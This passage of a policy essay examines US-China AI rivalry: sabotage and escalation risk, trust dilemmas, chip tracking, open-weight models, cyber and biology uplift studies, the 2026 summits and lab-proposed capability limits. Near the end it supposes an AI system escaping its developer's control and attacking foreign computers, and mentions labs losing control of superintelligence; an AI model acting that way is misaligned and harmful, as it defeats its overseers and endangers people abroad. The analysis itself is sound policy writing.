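Iran also had no nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both do. No government has bombed the nuclear weapons programme of a country that already had the bomb. A threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres is therefore hard to believe, and secret sabotage is much more likely.

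In the earlier example of repeated strikes, a state could accept a total expected loss of 7, and an escalation meant a loss of 100. If a secret cyberattack has a direct loss of 0.1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of escalating, its expected loss is 0.2, so the state can carry out 35 within that limit. Bombing a data centre, with a direct loss of 1 and a 5 per cent risk of escalation, has an expected loss of 6, so the state can do it only once. If the victim might mistake a cyberattack for the start of a larger attack, and the risk of escalation is really 2 per cent, the state can carry out only three cyberattacks.

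Even 35 cyberattacks might not delay an AI developer for long. One that still has its chips can restart from a saved copy of its model, perhaps losing only a few weeks.

### Why racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues against Americans who want their country to win the race to superintelligence outright. Supporters of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, rivals have a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it. Haste also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and winning could concentrate so much power that it destroys the winner's own democracy.

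Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. Suppose each gets 4 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than 4 points.

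A lot depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. A leader who thinks there is almost no risk of war or of losing control will see a prisoner's dilemma. Others see far more danger. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a leading safety researcher at the American company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10 per cent.

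In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can, could dominate everyone else. They think racing would make nuclear war more likely and safety research less effective, and they prefer cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence. If they are right about dominance, the winner would gain less than it hoped, but its rivals might still attack if they expected it to dominate them.

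### Promising not to dominate

A leading state could try to persuade its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling". The paper considers how the United States might provide this reassurance, but doesn't claim that doing so is the best option.

They see two main obstacles to a believable American promise. A promise is believable if breaking it would do the country that made it more harm than good, but AI could make the gain enormous and leave the United States with little to fear from other countries' disapproval. American intentions could also change, because voters elect new presidents and power may corrupt those who hold it. Together, these obstacles are an extreme form of Powell's commitment problem.

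Uncertainty makes the task easier. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will achieve it if it is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then trample China's interests. Multiplied together, these estimates put the overall danger at 10 per cent. If Chinese leaders would go to war only above 6 per cent, the United States could avoid war without convincing them that it is harmless. Lowering the 40 per cent estimate to 20 per cent would reduce the overall danger to 5 per cent.

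Patell and Guest discuss public promises, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and "foreclosure guarantees", which would make violating that sovereignty difficult or impossible. A foreclosure guarantee is stronger than a promise, but a government has to set it up before gaining the power to dominate, because afterwards it may no longer want to. The chance to agree on restraint could disappear well before anyone builds a superintelligence, as armies and companies come to depend on systems that a guarantee would limit.

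Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. American guarantees designed for China might not reassure Russia. AI could also cause wars between countries that build no advanced AI themselves. If a great power gave military AI to one of two hostile neighbours, the recipient might attack before the other caught up, as some Māori tribes did once they had muskets.

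### Chips and copies

To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Only a few companies can make these chips, and training the best models takes huge numbers of them. Sellers would need licences that recorded where each chip went. A chip could check its own location, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, by measuring how long signals took to arrive from known places. It would stop working if it crossed a forbidden border or couldn't get a regular electronic permit.

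They would also have companies guard their models against theft and train them to refuse dangerous requests. All great powers would benefit from this, since a plague released by a terrorist could kill both Americans and Chinese.

But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the finished model is a computer file. If its developer publishes the file, making the model "open-weight", anyone with suitable hardware can run it and try to train away its refusals. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the strongest models American companies sold. Guarding American labs does little to contain a capability that a Chinese company is about to release. To keep that capability from terrorists, the United States and China would have to agree on which models nobody should publish.

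The United States also uses chip controls to hold back China, its rival, which gives Chinese companies a reason to build an independent supply. An arrangement to track every chip would need China's help, but China may suspect that the real purpose is to keep it behind.

### What attackers can already do

AI has advanced fastest towards dangerous capabilities in computer hacking. In April 2026 a model broke into a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

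The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A real company's security staff might have stopped them. Still, hiring people with these skills would cost far more than $168. If open-weight models catch up within months, small groups could soon do things that once required an intelligence agency.

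Hendrycks and colleagues expect attackers to benefit most where owners are slow to repair software. An attacker needs only one flaw, and power stations and waterworks may go years without updates because they can't easily stop running. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, defenders eventually win by finding every flaw, but only if they fix them. AI may also make attacks harder to trace, which would weaken deterrence by retaliation.

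The evidence on biology is more reassuring, but older. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with AI or with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a doubling of the success rate.

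The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. If AI made each of five independent steps in a project 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be more than five times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, and using a pipette takes practice that a chatbot can't supply. But the participants used models from the middle of 2025, which are much weaker than those of December 2026. They were also beginners, so the trial can't show how much AI would help a trained scientist like Aum's head of biology.

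### Using the delay

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep AI capabilities scarce for long. The most advanced models are expensive at first, but the cost of matching them falls quickly as chips and methods improve. If a capability costs $1 billion to develop and the cost falls by two-thirds every year, it will cost about $37 million after three years and $1.4 million after six. Controls that at first covered a few large companies would have to extend to universities and eventually to people's homes.

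Toner proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The first companies to develop a dangerous capability can warn everyone else, and defenders can then repair software, screen DNA orders or prepare vaccines before most attackers get the same tools.

This works if the defences are ready before the buffer runs out, which looks difficult now. The new American rules on DNA screening, for example, are not yet fully in force. A company can patch a web browser in days, but a waterworks may need years to patch its systems. If the defences take two years and open-weight models catch up in six months, people will be exposed for eighteen months.

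Controls can still be useful under Toner's argument. Good security at AI companies and a delay before they publish a model's weights could lengthen the buffer, even if neither can keep a capability scarce for ever. Defenders can also start before the warning comes, since governments already know they need better ventilation and safer software. But a longer buffer is little help if nobody can build a defence.

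### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

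*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

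Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced what he called a major achievement, an agreement between the presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

China's published account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the report doesn't mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. An officer could be involved yet decide very little if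 she has only ten seconds to approve a list of targets.

The two countries had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). If Bessent's account is right, the new promise covers far more weapons and is harder to check, because an inspector can't tell from looking at a drone whether a person or a program chose its target.

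Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit how capable its models become, let the other inspect its data centres, stop publishing open-weight models or refrain from sabotage. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told reporters that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead.

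The incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers, a quick warning might stop the victim from treating it as an act of war. A call could also show that suspected sabotage was really a bug. But a government whose secret project had gone wrong might choose not to use the channel.

It does much less to ease the fear of dominance. China would benefit from learning that an American model had escaped, but it might worry more if it learned that one was working perfectly.

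### Limits between companies

Some AI companies have gone further than their governments. ABC News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was slowing down too. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

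They suggest using perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement because it takes little computation and produces a single figure.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text.

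States have found ways around narrow arms limits before. The naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the powers then competed to build heavy cruisers. An AI limit based on several measures, including what models can do in practical tests, would be harder to evade but also harder to agree on.

Competitors that accept a limit also need to know that the others are keeping it. A lab could report the results of an old model while using a better one internally. If Chinese companies stay out of an agreement, American ones will be in the same position as Washington and Moscow when China built the missiles their treaty banned. An agreement between companies might work as a trial for one between governments, but it can't replace a government agreement.

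### How far AI resembles the bomb

Building the most advanced AI is a lot like enriching uranium, because only a few organisations can do it and it takes scarce equipment and large plants that use a lot of power and that rivals can see from space. A few governments could therefore limit the most advanced projects without monitoring the whole world, as the nuclear supplier states did with reactors and enrichment plants.

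A finished AI model is harder to track than nuclear material. Iran's missing uranium can be in only a limited number of places. A stolen model may fit on a few hard drives, and its owner still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. Disarmament would also be harder to verify. Inspectors could account for South Africa's uranium after it gave up its bombs, but no country could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

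Restraint also requires a larger sacrifice with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country that gives up better AI may lose medicines, profits and economic growth, whereas giving up nuclear weapons loses it no customers. In the earlier model of an agreement between two states, if each gave up 2.9 through restraint instead of 2, it would have to value next year at 97 per cent as much as this year, up from 67 per cent, to keep the agreement. Banning only the most dangerous uses or training methods would require less sacrifice, but the parties would have to tell these apart from ordinary work.

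Nuclear weapons also gave governments a fairly clear threshold, a country's first bomb test, which other countries could usually detect. AI improves in small steps, and many of its abilities are both useful and dangerous, such as finding software flaws, which can help a bank secure its systems or a thief break into them.

AI could also act against its owner's wishes, which no bomb can do. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect to gain if the other's weapons failed to work. If a Chinese lab loses control of a superintelligence, Americans could die too, so the United States has a selfish reason to help Chinese labs keep control of their models. That gives the two countries more to cooperate on than bombs alone would. But better control also makes a model more useful to an army, so a government that fears its rival's success as much as its accidents may decide not to help.
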